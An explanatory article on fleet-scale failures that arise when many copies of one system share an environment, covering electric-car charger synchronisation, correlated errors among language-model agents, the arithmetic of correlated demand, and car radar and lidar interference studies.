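# Failures that arise only when many copies of one AI system share an environment

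## What changes when one system becomes many

Some failures of automated systems appear only when many copies of the same system work in one place. A home electric-car charger, for example, typically draws 7 kilowatts, too little to matter to a national grid. But many chargers run software that waits for cheap-rate electricity, and if the cheap rate begins at the same minute everywhere, they all switch on together. *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (Sygensys, 2022), a study for the operator of Britain's electricity system, started from forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in 2035. If only 2% of their chargers came on at once, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts, a larger shock than the loss of supply in August 2019, which interrupted power to over a million customers.

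Every charger in this example works correctly and would pass a bench test, so the British remedy is to stagger their timing. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require each charge point to wait for a random time, up to 600 seconds by default, before it starts or changes its rate. In *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging*, the Department for Transport (2021) explained that large numbers of charge points might otherwise switch on or off at once, and conceded that rules for single devices could not fully remove the risk. Sygensys expected that even with random delays, price-driven demand could climb by several gigawatts in a short time.

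A copy, or instance, is one running system with the same, or nearly the same, hardware design, software or model weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) as the others. A fleet is all the copies that act in one environment at the same time, whether they are cars, radios or software agents. A fleet-scale failure is a harm that is absent or negligible with one copy and appears as the number of copies grows, even though no copy's design changes. The chargers fail through synchronisation, which means they act at the same moments because they follow the same rule on the same signal.

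### Defects that merely add up

A fault that every copy carries differs from a failure that requires many copies, because it can appear when only one copy is running. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A recall in June concerned a similar fault in almost 4,000 cars, all of which had it, according to the US regulator (ABC7, 2026, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*). A single car can show the fault at a coned-off lane with no other Waymos present. Ten times as many cars would produce about ten times as many incidents, at the same rate per car.

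A large fleet can help expose a defect of this kind. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counted at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Spread evenly over the fleet, that is roughly one incident per car every half century, so a single car in ordinary service might never have had one. But a staged test with cones needs only one car. It would be a single-agent evaluation, which measures one copy in an environment with no other copies, or too few to matter.

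*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports both group failures that can be predicted from one agent's accuracy and failures that cannot. In its experiments, a group succeeded only if every agent ended with the correct action. With one model, each agent in a group of ten was right 96% of the time. Ten independent agents with that accuracy would all be right 66.5% of the time (0.96^10), close to the 68.9% that the real groups achieved. With Muse Spark 1.1, the agents themselves did worse in larger groups. As groups grew from two agents to ten, the share of agents that made a query during the task fell from 47.8% to 17.6%, and the accuracy of each agent's final action fell by as much. Multiplying a single agent's score would not have predicted this decline.

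### Crowding, correlated errors and self-generated noise

Crowding happens when copies need the same limited resource at the same time, such as a stretch of road, a radio channel, or a human helper on the phone. If each copy uses an amount d and the capacity is C, trouble starts when the copies active together need more than C. A single copy causes no crowding as long as d is below C, which designers normally ensure. Crowding doesn't require identical copies, since human drivers also fill roads, but identical copies add the problem of acting at the same time. People who want cheap power plug in at different moments of the evening, whereas identical programs with the same tariff table act in the same second. Game theorists study a simple form of the problem as the El Farol game, in which a bar is worth visiting only if enough people stay at home.

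Correlated errors are mistakes that copies make on the same occasion, so that the errors do not average out. If each copy is wrong 5% of the time, three copies are all wrong on one occasion in 8,000 when they err independently, but on one in 20 when they always err together. A single copy still errs, but it has no second copy to share the mistake, and nobody is relying on another copy to catch it, as people do when they let several copies vote. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured the effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. When one sample of the language model Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, the other three samples misread the same teammate 78% of the time.

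When copies of a system share a defect, their errors can be correlated, and the harm then depends on what triggers the defect. A fault in handling traffic cones affects only a few self-driving cars at a time, because cones are present on only some stretches of road. A fault in handling something that reaches every car at once, such as a city-wide power cut, can affect the whole fleet in the same minute. Both faults might cause the same average number of failures per year.

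Self-generated noise arises when the output of some copies misleads others. A car radar sends out a signal and measures the echo, and a signal from a second radar on the same band can pass for that echo. Similarly, one software agent can write a wrong claim into a shared file, and the next agent can take it for a fact. With one copy the noise vanishes, provided the copy can separate its own output from information about the world. A radar does this by comparing the echo with the signal it has just sent. A software agent may fail to do this when it rereads its own old notes, so the mechanism can exist in a weak form even at N = 1.

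### The arithmetic of acting alike

When copies act alike, the average of their total demand stays where it was and the spread grows. Suppose each of N copies makes a demand with variance s², and the demands of any two copies have correlation r. The variance of the total is the sum of the N separate variances plus a covariance of r s² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

Variance of total = N s² [1 + (N − 1) r]

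When N = 1, the bracket equals 1 for any r, so no number of measurements on a single copy can reveal r. In a large fleet, the term with r dominates. Even r = 0.01, a correlation that is hard to detect between any two copies, nearly doubles the variance for a fleet of 100.

Suppose 100 agents share a service that can handle 20 requests at once. On each occasion, every agent makes a request with probability 0.1, so an average of 10 requests arrive, half the capacity. The variance for one agent is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the agents decide independently, the total has a variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so the limit of 20 is more than three standard deviations above the average.

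Now let r = 0.1. The beta-binomial distribution is a common way to model this. On each occasion, the model draws one shared request probability from a beta distribution with mean 0.1 (parameters 0.9 and 8.1), and each agent then decides independently with that probability. The shared draw represents whatever all the agents see, such as a price or a news item. Each agent taken alone behaves as before, making a request on one occasion in ten. For any two agents, the only change is that both make a request on 1.9% of occasions instead of 1%.

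| | Independent agents | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Request rate of one agent | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of requests | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 9.9 |
| Chance that nobody asks | 0.003% | 9.7% |
| Chance of more than 20 requests | 0.08% | 14% |

Overload rises from less than once in a thousand occasions to about once in seven. The service also stands idle on nearly a tenth of occasions, which practically never happened before. Overload remains as common in a larger system. With 1,000 agents and a capacity of 200, independent agents would almost never overload the service, because their fluctuations average out, but with r = 0.1 overload still occurs on about 14% of occasions.

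In this example, the correlation r determines the variance of the total, but not how often the total passes a given limit. Suppose instead that all the agents copy a single decision on 10% of occasions and decide independently on the rest. The correlation is again 0.1, but overload now happens on only 1.1% of occasions, and nearly every overload consists of all 100 agents asking at once. Sizing a safety margin therefore requires knowing what the copies share, as well as how strongly they correlate.

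In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a small version of this with real models. Four agents, each a separate call to the same model, decided without communicating whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was the squared distance between the fraction taking part and a target of one third. Each prompt included an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the task, and GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to take part when that number fell in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had a different identifier, the groups did about as well as they would have with independent random choices. When all four shared one identifier, average participation stayed about the same, but 91% of the GPT groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with 19% and 22% for independent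 choices.

The loss rose to between 3.5 and 3.8 times what it would be if the copies acted independently. For four copies, the bracketed term in the formula reaches its maximum of 4 at r = 1, so these agents were acting almost identically, which their individual participation rates did not show.

### The idea in research on AI risk

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives a taxonomy that covers this problem. It first sorts failures by what the agents are trying to do. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, as between sellers in a market. The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection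 pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or capabilities that only the group has) and multi-agent security.

Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" under network effects. Training a leading model costs so much that few organisations can do it, so a small number of similar models will probably end up running a great many agents, which will then share weaknesses and biases. Overlapping training data makes the models even more alike. Hammond and colleagues also note that new developers had recently built state-of-the-art models more cheaply, which counts against this argument.

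The other mechanisms fall elsewhere in the taxonomy. Synchronisation appears under destabilising dynamics, in a comment on the 2010 stock-market "flash crash" that traders with similar strategies may all sell at once when they react to a common signal. Crowding is closest to miscoordination, or to conflict when the agents serve rival owners. Self-generated noise resembles what Hammond and colleagues call error propagation, which they tested by having GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, each time from the previous version, and then answer factual questions about the original articles. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This happened without any malicious agent, although the chain was artificial because each version replaced its source entirely.

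In all these cases, as Hammond and colleagues put it, a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally. They complain that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Statisticians call a related problem interference between test units. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) gives a recent example with language-model agents that sort security alerts. When a minority of agents always argued for one decision, the group reached sharply different results on alerts that an agent working alone judged almost identically.

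*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), calls correlated failure among agents built on the same or similar models "monoculture collapse". In the report's hypothetical example, a bank's fraud-detection system has five specialised agents, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misclassifies, all five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree. The report distinguishes monoculture collapse, which can happen without any communication between agents, from conformity bias, in which agents talk one another into an error.

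The institute's later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, says the idea was largely theoretical in mid-2025. It cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Buying models from several suppliers may therefore bring less variety than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also makes this point.

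The best-measured fleet-scale failures still come from sensors and radios, because an engineer can switch on a second transmitter, then a tenth, control the power and distance of each, and count the false readings. Applying these lessons to AI agents is an argument by analogy, which has to be tested against evidence from robotaxi fleets and groups of language-model agents. The variance formula carries over, since it holds for any copies that make demands, but the physics does not. Radio interference weakens with distance in a known way, while the effect of a misleading message depends on how the receiving agent interprets it. The value of r is also not a fixed property of a language model. When Ezaki and colleagues changed the label on the shared identifier from "agent_id" to "record_id", 59% of GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous, which is still three times what independent choice would give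 but far below the 91% in the earlier run.

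## Car radars that interfere with one another

Driver aids such as adaptive cruise control, automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings use radar because it measures distance and speed directly and keeps working in rain, fog and darkness. Most car radars transmit between 76 and 81 gigahertz, and no authority or protocol assigns each one a time to transmit or a part of the band. One car's signal can therefore enter another car's receiver as noise.

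### From chirp to distance

Many car radars use a frequency-modulated continuous wave (FMCW). The transmitter emits a chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs at a steady rate for some tens of microseconds. This rate is the slope, written α. When the chirp meets an object at distance R, part of it returns after a delay τ = 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The receiver multiplies the echo by the chirp that the radar is sending at that moment, a step called mixing, and the result contains a tone at the difference between the two frequencies. Echo and outgoing chirp climb at the same rate, so the difference stays constant. Engineers call it the beat frequency, and it gives the distance:

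f_b = ατ = 2αR/c, so R = c f_b / 2α

If a chirp's frequency rises by 10 megahertz per microsecond, an echo that returns after 0.1 microseconds is 1 megahertz lower than the outgoing chirp. The signal travels 30 m out and back in that time, so the object is 15 m away.

Several objects produce several tones at once. A low-pass filter removes everything above a cut-off frequency, and a Fourier transform sorts the rest into range bins, each covering a small interval of distance. The radar repeats the chirp hundreds of times, and the phase of a moving object's tone shifts slightly from one chirp to the next. A second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps, uses this shift to calculate the object's speed. A detector then reports an object wherever the power in a bin exceeds a threshold.

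### What another car's chirp does

Suppose a second car's radar uses the same slope and starting frequency, and its chirp arrives 0.1 microseconds after the first radar began its own. The first radar's mixer multiplies any signal the antenna delivers, so the output is again a steady tone of 1 megahertz. The radar then reports an object 15 m away, which engineers call a ghost target, even though the road there may be empty.

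The ghost's distance depends much more on the offset between the two radars' chirps than on where the second car is. That offset is arbitrary because the cars have independent clocks. If both radars had started at exactly the same moment, the ghost would appear at half the second car's true distance, because the signal would have travelled the 30 m only one way. The clocks also drift. If their rates differ by one part in a million, the offset changes by 0.02 microseconds over a 20-millisecond series of chirps, which moves the ghost by 3 m.

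Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, a study from General Motors, derive the general case. In their model, the frequency of the interfering signal after mixing is

f(t) = (f_v − f_i + α_i τ) + (α_v − α_i) t

Here f_v and α_v are the starting frequency and slope of the receiving radar, f_i and α_i are those of the interfering radar, and τ is now the time offset between the two chirps. If the slopes are equal, the last term vanishes and the output is a steady tone, which passes the filter only if the first bracket is small. In the example above, a radar that starts 100 megahertz higher produces no ghost unless its chirp also arrives about 10 microseconds late.

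When the slopes are unequal, the output frequency sweeps. If the slopes are 10 and 30 megahertz per microsecond, the frequency difference changes by 20 megahertz every microsecond and crosses a receiver band 10 megahertz wide in half a microsecond. A burst this short contains a broad mixture of frequencies, which the Fourier transform spreads over many range bins. This raises the noise floor, the background level that an echo must exceed, in all of those bins and hides the weakest echoes, but no single bin shows a false object.

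Many real pairs of radars lie between these two cases. According to *Mitigating Automotive Radar Interference using Onboard Intelligent Reflective Surface* (2024), even radars with the same nominal bandwidth and chirp duration can have slopes that differ by up to 10%. With a slope of 10 megahertz per microsecond, a 5% mismatch makes the tone drift by 10 megahertz over a 20-microsecond chirp, which smears the ghost over 150 m of apparent distance. To keep the smear within 3 m, the slopes must match to within 0.1%. Sharp ghosts are therefore mainly a risk between nearly identical radars.

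Any one pair of radars rarely produces a ghost, even when the two are identical. *Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation Using Adaptive Noise Canceller* (2019) estimates the probability as the receiver's bandwidth divided by the chirp's bandwidth. For the radar in the paper's experiment, this was 9 megahertz out of 750, or 1.2%. The paper also cites two other estimates of 0.1% or less. *Matrix-Pencil Approach-Based Interference Mitigation for FMCW Radar Systems* (2021) describes the same limit in terms of time, with a strong ghost appearing only if the other radar's chirp arrives within the window set by the receiving radar's maximum range. But the chance of a ghost grows with the number of copies. With 30 identical radars in range and independent timing, the chance of at least one ghost would be about 30% (1 − 0.988^30). Tracking software then discards some ghosts because they do not move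 as a real vehicle would.

### Why a direct signal drowns out an echo

An interfering signal travels one way, and an echo has to travel out and back. Buller, Garbarino and colleagues, in *Estimating Expected Levels of Mutual Interference in Automotive Radar*, set the two standard formulas side by side. For two identical radars with transmitted power P, antenna gain G and wavelength λ, at a distance R from each other, the received powers are

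Interference = P G² λ² / (4πR)²

Echo = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

The radar cross-section σ measures how strongly an object reflects radar, and is about 10 m² for a car. Dividing the first formula by the second gives 4πR²/σ. At 100 m, the oncoming car's radar therefore delivers about 12,600 times as much power as that car's echo. This ratio is 41 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. The receiver avoids most of this interference when the two signals differ in time, frequency or direction.

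Because the power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a rise of X dB in the noise floor multiplies the greatest distance at which the radar can detect a given object by 10^(−X/40). A rise of 12 dB halves that distance.

### The Radar Congestion Study

*Radar Congestion Study* (Buller, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimated these effects for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It built on MOSARIM (More Safety for All by Radar Interference Mitigation), a project that the European Union funded from January 2010. The project's partners studied interference through simulations and road tests, ranked possible countermeasures, and used a "norm-interferer", a standard source of interference for testing individual radars. They kept much of the sensor data confidential, so outsiders could not learn how particular products had performed. The problem still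 lay in the future, since fewer than 1% of cars had radar, according to a 2013 paper quoted in the 2018 study.

The American team defined generic long-, medium- and short-range radars and checked the specifications with engineers from the suppliers Delphi and Bosch. It assumed that each radar picks its frequency at random within the band and that no two are synchronised. It then calculated the average interference in five traffic situations and fed it as noise into a simulated collision-warning system. The table compares the interference with the echo of a reference object that the radar should be able to detect. Tracking range is the distance at which the simulated radar first forms a track that lasts until the collision, expressed as a share of that distance without interference.

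| Situation | Receiving radar | Interference relative to echo (76–77 GHz) | Tracking range left, 76–77 GHz | Tracking range left, 76–81 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming traffic | Long-range | +34 dB | 11% | 16% |
| Oncoming traffic | Medium-range | +34 dB | 33% | 44% |
| Passing traffic, signals reflected off the car ahead | Long-range | −3 dB | 100% | 100% |
| Passing traffic, signals reflected off the car ahead | Medium-range | 0 dB | 88% | 94% |
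| One car alongside, signals reflected off the car ahead | Long-range | +11 dB | 100% | 100% |
| One car alongside, signals reflected off the car ahead | Medium-range | +5 dB | 65% | 70% |
| Backing out of a parking space into long-range radars | Short-range | +29 dB | 25% | 41% |
| Backing out of a parking space into medium-range radars | Short-range | +25 dB | 23% | 34% |
| Rear radar facing a long-range radar behind it | Short-range | +48 dB | not simulated | not simulated |

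Direct signals cause most of the interference, as the formulas suggest. For long-range radars in oncoming traffic, the study reports interference 34 dB above the echo in one passage and 38 dB in another, both of which are thousands of times the echo's power. In the simulation, a car travelling at 80 km/h approached one travelling at 20 km/h. Without interference, the faster car's radar tracked the slower car from 196 m, almost 12 seconds before the collision. With oncoming cars every 15 m on average, it tracked the slower car only from 21 m, about 1.3 seconds before the collision.

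According to the interference formula, roughly four-fifths of the interference comes from oncoming cars less than 100 m away, or about five cars at that spacing. Spreading the radars over a band five times as wide lowers the interference by 7 dB, because fewer of them overlap, but recovers little of the lost range.

These figures apply to a radar with no defence against interference, on an open road where no car blocks another's signal. They also exclude ghost targets, because Buller and colleagues treated all interference as noise. They did so because the effect of similar waveforms depends on each product's signal processing, and they called for physical tests of interference from similar waveforms.

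They also interviewed three carmakers (Fiat-Chrysler, Ford and General Motors) and six suppliers about their testing between January and March 2017. Companies tested radars of the same brand against each other mainly to make sure that several radars on one car would not disturb one another. Tests against rival brands typically involved only two radars at a time, in a few situations and with a few major makes. Some manufacturers said that their hardware could perform worse near similar units. The carmakers did not usually test for interference themselves and assumed that their suppliers did.

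### Trials with up to thirty interfering radars

Longman and colleagues provided much of the missing physical evidence. They first simulated a six-lane highway where cars and trucks could block radar signals and concrete walls on both sides could reflect them. The road held 49, 143 or 334 vehicles. Each equipped vehicle had one radar facing forward, three (one in front and two at the rear corners), or seven covering all sides. The slopes, timings and frequencies of the radar signals varied at random within the range typical of each radar type. The researchers then raised the share of vehicles with radar (the penetration rate) and counted how often the radar under test detected its target.

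With few vehicles on the road, the radar detected its target more than 95% of the time. In denser traffic where a large share of cars had radar, the detection rate fell below 20%. It fell most when each car had seven radars and least when each had one. A car maker that adds radars to improve its own car's detection therefore worsens detection for other cars.

The radar performed worse on the road with 143 vehicles than on the one with 334, so the fullest road was not the hardest test. Cars block radar signals, and only 23 of the 334 vehicles had a clear line of sight to the car under test, compared with 33 of the 143. Line of sight cannot be the whole explanation, because the radar worked well on the emptiest road, where 31 of the 49 vehicles had a clear line of sight. Those vehicles were probably farther away on average, so their signals arrived weaker.

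For the physical trials, the researchers placed 30 small radars 7 m from a radar under test, in a chamber that absorbs reflections. When they switched on 5, then 15, then all 30, the noise floor in the first radar tested rose by 2.5, 5 and 8 dB. Simple addition gives almost the same result. If each interferer contributes an equal amount of noise and five raise the floor by 2.5 dB, then 15 should raise it by 5.2 dB and 30 by 7.5 dB. A single interferer would raise it by only 0.6 dB, and someone running a one-on-one test of the kind that suppliers described in 2017 could easily dismiss such a small change.

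To check the simulation, the team placed 15 of the small radars outdoors at 5, 10 and 15 m, where their weak signals matched those of long-range radars at 55, 110 and 165 m. The noise floor rose by 6.5 dB, which corresponds to a 31% loss of range and is within about 1.5 dB of the simulated value.

Another outdoor trial tested the effect of similarity. It surrounded a more advanced radar with 30 interferers. The first 20 used the varied waveforms of the simulation, and the last ten used a waveform similar to the radar's own. A target at 180 m became harder to detect with seven interferers switched on and vanished after twelve. Signal quality dropped most when the ten similar radars were switched on. By the end, the maximum detection range had fallen from 200 m to 80 m. By the fourth-power rule, a 16 dB rise in noise would cause this loss of range, which is twice the decibel rise that 30 interferers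 produced in the first radar. The comparison is rough, because the radars and the layouts differed. The similar radars were also switched on last, when 20 others were already running, and reversing the order would have separated the effect of similarity from the effect of number more cleanly.

The same interference caused opposite errors in two radar products. One compared echoes with a fixed threshold and, in the chamber, reported many objects that did not exist. The other adjusted its threshold to the noise in neighbouring bins, a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR). It reported no false objects but missed weak real ones because its threshold rose with the noise.

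### Losing several frames in a row

A radar groups its chirps into frames, and a car can tolerate losing one frame because the next arrives within a fraction of a second. In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated how often a radar loses three frames in a row. They used a traffic simulator to place vehicles on a highway with three lanes each way, at 60, 150 and 270 vehicles per kilometre. They gave every vehicle the same radar settings to represent the bad case, in which waveforms are similar, and justified this by noting that different makers use only a limited number of configurations in practice.

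The model treats a radar as a potential interferer if its signal can reach the receiving radar, directly or after one reflection. Whether it does interfere depends on timing and frequency. A frame counts as lost if interference spoils 5% of its chirps, such as 100 out of 2,000 in a forward-facing radar. With more than 20 potential interferers and less than 1.5 gigahertz of bandwidth to share, the chance of losing three frames in a row is well above 50%, even when the radars change frequency at random.

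Suppose that forward-facing radars share 1.5 gigahertz of spectrum and pick a new random frequency for every frame. With one potential interferer, the paper's formulas give a radar about a 0.1% chance of losing three given frames in a row. With 20 potential interferers, the same radar with the same settings has about a 67% chance.

The formulas also show why the timing of failures matters as much as their average number. Suppose 20 potential interferers share 3 gigahertz. A radar loses about 62% of its frames on average, whether all the radars keep their starting frequencies or pick new ones for each frame. But the chance of three losses in a row is about 55% with fixed frequencies and 24% with changing ones. A radar on a fixed frequency that clashes with a neighbour keeps clashing, so its losses cluster, whereas changing frequency makes the losses independent from frame to frame. This is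 the same effect of correlation as in the example of the 100 agents, except that here the failures are correlated over time.

Like Longman's team, Bazzi and colleagues found that forward-facing radars get the most interference in traffic that is dense but not congested, because in a jam the other cars block most direct signals. For corner radars, which reach only a few lanes, the number of interfering radars always rose with traffic.

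Several of the model's assumptions are pessimistic. The researchers call their 5% limit conservative, and in their results, if a forward-facing radar can still work with 10% of its chirps spoiled, changing frequency at every chirp almost eliminates failures. The main settings come from plans for a future band around 140 gigahertz, but the methods ranked the same when the researchers varied those settings.

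The model's formula for hopping at every chirp is optimistic because it counts a frame as lost only if a single interferer spoils 100 chirps on its own. With 3 gigahertz of bandwidth, each interferer spoils about 28 chirps per frame on average, so almost none reaches that limit. But twenty interferers together would spoil close to 500 of the 2,000 chirps, well over both the 5% and the 10% limits. So hopping at every chirp may help much less than the paper reports when many interferers are in range.

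### Remedies and the agreement they require

A radar maker can apply some remedies alone, but others work only if all makers follow the same rule. MOSARIM's 2012 ranking put CFAR detection first, but Buller and colleagues dropped it from their own list in 2018. They argued that it suppresses false alarms by making the radar less sensitive, which is a poor trade-off for an automated car in constant interference. MOSARIM's second-ranked method was for a radar to detect interference and move to another frequency. The MOSARIM partners rated the benefit as unlimited between two radars but smaller when many share the band. If each radar needs 200 megahertz, a band of 1,000 megahertz has room for only five, so a sixth cannot avoid interference by changing frequency.

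Longman and colleagues compared four methods from MOSARIM in their highway simulation:

- Fixed frequencies: each mounting position on the car, such as front or side, gets its own part of the band. This helped more than polarisation did, but it weakened on busy roads at high penetration rates, especially for side-facing radars when every car had seven radars. It also leaves each radar less bandwidth, and a radar needs bandwidth to separate objects that are close together.
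- Polarisation: radars in different positions send waves that oscillate at right angles to one another, so that each antenna largely rejects the other's signal. The method suppresses about 15 dB in principle, but reflections rotate the waves, and the improvement was moderate.
- Time dithering: each radar inserts random pauses between its chirps. The benefit was negligible, because the simulated radars already differed at random and rarely fell into a lasting pattern of collisions. Dithering could help more among identical radars, which this simulation did not include.
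- Time-frequency coding: all radars synchronise their clocks, for instance by satellite navigation, and use separate slots of time and frequency. This kept detection high even at high penetration rates and was the best of the four.

Fixed frequencies and polarisation both need an industry-wide convention. Buller and colleagues estimated that separate bands for forward- and rear-facing radars would remove 60 to 80 dB of interference between them, more than any other remedy they listed, and that polarisation would remove 10 to 15 dB. Bazzi and colleagues are more sceptical about polarisation because bumpers rotate the waves, signals from the side arrive at the wrong angle, and makers would rather fit the same antenna everywhere than stock several versions. Time-frequency coding needs the most agreement, since makers would have to share a clock and a rule for allocating slots.

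Bazzi and colleagues chose to study uncoordinated randomisation because it needs none of this. Changing frequency at every frame was never worse than keeping one frequency, and it was the best option when bandwidth was scarce. Changing at every chirp did better still once the band was wide enough, though the doubt about the formula applies to this result. They also tested a "compass" rule, which assigns each radar a part of the band according to the direction it faces. The rule cut the number of potential interferers but halved the bandwidth within which each radar could hop, and in most cases the loss outweighed the gain.

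| Remedy | Main finding | Needs agreement among makers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency bands by mounting position | Very effective between front and rear radars, weaker in dense traffic | Yes |
| Polarisation | At most about 15 dB | Yes |
| Time dithering | Negligible when waveforms already vary | No |
| Time-frequency coding | Best of the four methods in the highway simulation | Yes |
| Random frequency for each frame | Breaks up runs of lost frames | No |
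| Random frequency for each chirp | Best with a wide band, but probably overestimated | No |
| Compass rule | Usually counterproductive | Yes, on which direction uses which band |

Current products appear to use none of the stronger options. According to *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026), a radar on the market today probably picks a random starting frequency and keeps it, and changing it arbitrarily from chirp to chirp is still hard to implement. Buller and colleagues list other defences available within a single radar: repairing the damaged part of the signal (3 to 20 dB), the narrow filter after the mixer (10 dB), and antenna arrays that focus reception in one direction (5 to 10 dB). They estimate that a long-range radar in oncoming traffic must overcome about 40 dB. The available techniques might just reach that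 figure, but only if makers also agree on polarisation.

### Evidence from the road

Researchers who warn about future interference also say that it is under control for now. Longman and colleagues call it manageable because relatively few vehicles carry radar, and Bazzi and colleagues describe it as not critical today. Around 2020, Aydogdu, Keskin and colleagues, whose team included engineers from Volvo and the supplier Veoneer, wrote that interference already affected car radars to some extent but that customers were unlikely to notice because makers kept improving their products.

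A manager at STMicroelectronics, which sells radar chips, was more pessimistic. In CleanTechnica's *AV Radar* (2021), he said that interference was "already an issue" with radar on 25% of new vehicles, and that anyone recording in real traffic could easily find transmissions from several cars. Neither statement is based on a count of missed obstacles, false brakings or crashes, and finding another radar's signal does not show that it caused a wrong decision. The best evidence of harm still comes from outdoor experiments with real radars, which show lost range but no accidents.

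Interference may become a bigger problem as the number of car radars rises. The United States, the European Union and Japan have adopted requirements for automatic emergency braking, which often relies on a forward-facing radar, and cars with more automation carry several more. Longman's simulations suggest that in dense enough traffic, a radar without protection against interference can fall short of what driver assistance requires even when a fairly small share of cars have radar. Because old cars are replaced slowly, a fault in how radars share the band would persist for many years after makers had agreed on a remedy.

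Harm from interference would also be hard to recognise in accident data. A radar with an adaptive threshold reports fewer objects under interference and raises no alarm. Unless it also records its noise level, its log looks the same as one from an emptier road.

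## Laser scanners, depth cameras and bats

Radar, lidar, some depth cameras and bats all send out a signal and measure what comes back. Lidar uses laser light, these depth cameras use a pattern of infrared dots, and bats use ultrasound. All of them can pick up a neighbour's signal, but the harm from adding more copies varies widely, and in several experiments it was small.

### How another lidar's pulse becomes a false point

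A typical lidar fires a laser pulse lasting 5 to 20 nanoseconds and calculates distance from the time the reflection takes to return. It repeats this in many directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made of dots.

*Alien Pulse Rejection in Concurrent Firing LIDAR* (2022) explains that a lidar receiver cannot distinguish its own pulse from a similar one fired by another unit. If a stray pulse arrives while the lidar is measuring, the lidar records a point in the direction it is facing, at a distance calculated from the pulse's arrival time, even if nothing is there. The stray pulse may come straight from the other unit (direct interference) or bounce off a surface first (indirect interference).

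A false point requires a coincidence in both space and time, and Grollius's doctoral thesis on lidar interference treats the two probabilities separately. As a rough example, suppose two lidars each sweep a beam 0.1° wide around a full circle, in the same plane, and fire 100,000 times a second. With a range of 200 m, each listens for 1.33 microseconds after every pulse, or 13% of the time. When the first lidar points at a patch of wall, the second has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of pointing at the same patch. Together these give a stray reading for about one pulse in 27,000, or four false points a second. Thirty other lidars would cause about 110 a second, still only 0.1% of the first lidar's pulses.

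A car radar's beam is many degrees wide and its chirps last tens of microseconds, so two radars overlap far more often than two lidars do. Lidar software can also discard an isolated point fairly safely, because a real object usually returns many points.

The estimate assumes the two scans are independent. Two lidars that rotate at exactly the same speed may face the same patch on every turn, so that their false points recur in one place. *Alien Pulse Rejection* mentions running the motors at slightly different speeds as one remedy. Sensors that light up a whole scene at once don't have the protection of a narrow beam.

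### Measurements with two or more units

*ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) tested a robot's many lidars and depth cameras individually and then all together. Most of the lidars were as precise together as alone, but three units, of two models, recorded stray points behind a wall or below the floor. These three still detected every real object with plenty of good points, so a suitable filter could restore their precision.

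In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, the lidar on an oncoming car caused 18,111 noise points at a distance of 1 m but 467 at 3 m. The researchers attribute the drop to the sensor's defence against interference, though the greater distance would also have weakened the stray light. A draft ISO standard for car lidars lists resistance to interference and ghost points among the characteristics to test.

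Dow, Manduhu and colleagues (2025), in *SSCATeR*, checked whether stray points lead to wrong detections. They flew two drones with the same model of lidar near an aircraft hangar, sometimes face to face and sometimes in positions where one lidar would pick up the other's reflections. Two neural networks searched 1,810 frames for drones. The researchers attributed 20 of one network's 106 false detections to interference, and 33 of the other's 332. They found no missed drone that they could reasonably attribute to interference. Without the interference errors, mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) would have been less than 0.04 percentage points higher.

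Direct light created many more stray points than reflected light, yet the two caused false detections at similar rates. Dow and colleagues think this is because the direct points were much brighter than those from a real drone, so the networks seldom misclassified them as a drone. These results come from only two lidars. The researchers also trained the networks on frames from the same set of recordings, so the networks may have learned to ignore interference that would cause false detections in other networks.

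Small depth sensors sharing a room did worse. *DeLiDAR*, by Rathnayake, Sutradhar and colleagues, tested one, three and then five units at once. The average error without interference was 20 cm for one product and 13 cm for another. With more units, the errors grew, varied more, or both.

### Codes and random timing

A lidar can mark its light so that the receiver recognises it, for example by varying the gaps between pulses at random. The lidar knows when it fired, so its own echoes from a given object return after the same delay, while a neighbour's pulses arrive after a different delay each time. The false points then scatter over many distances and do not form a surface.

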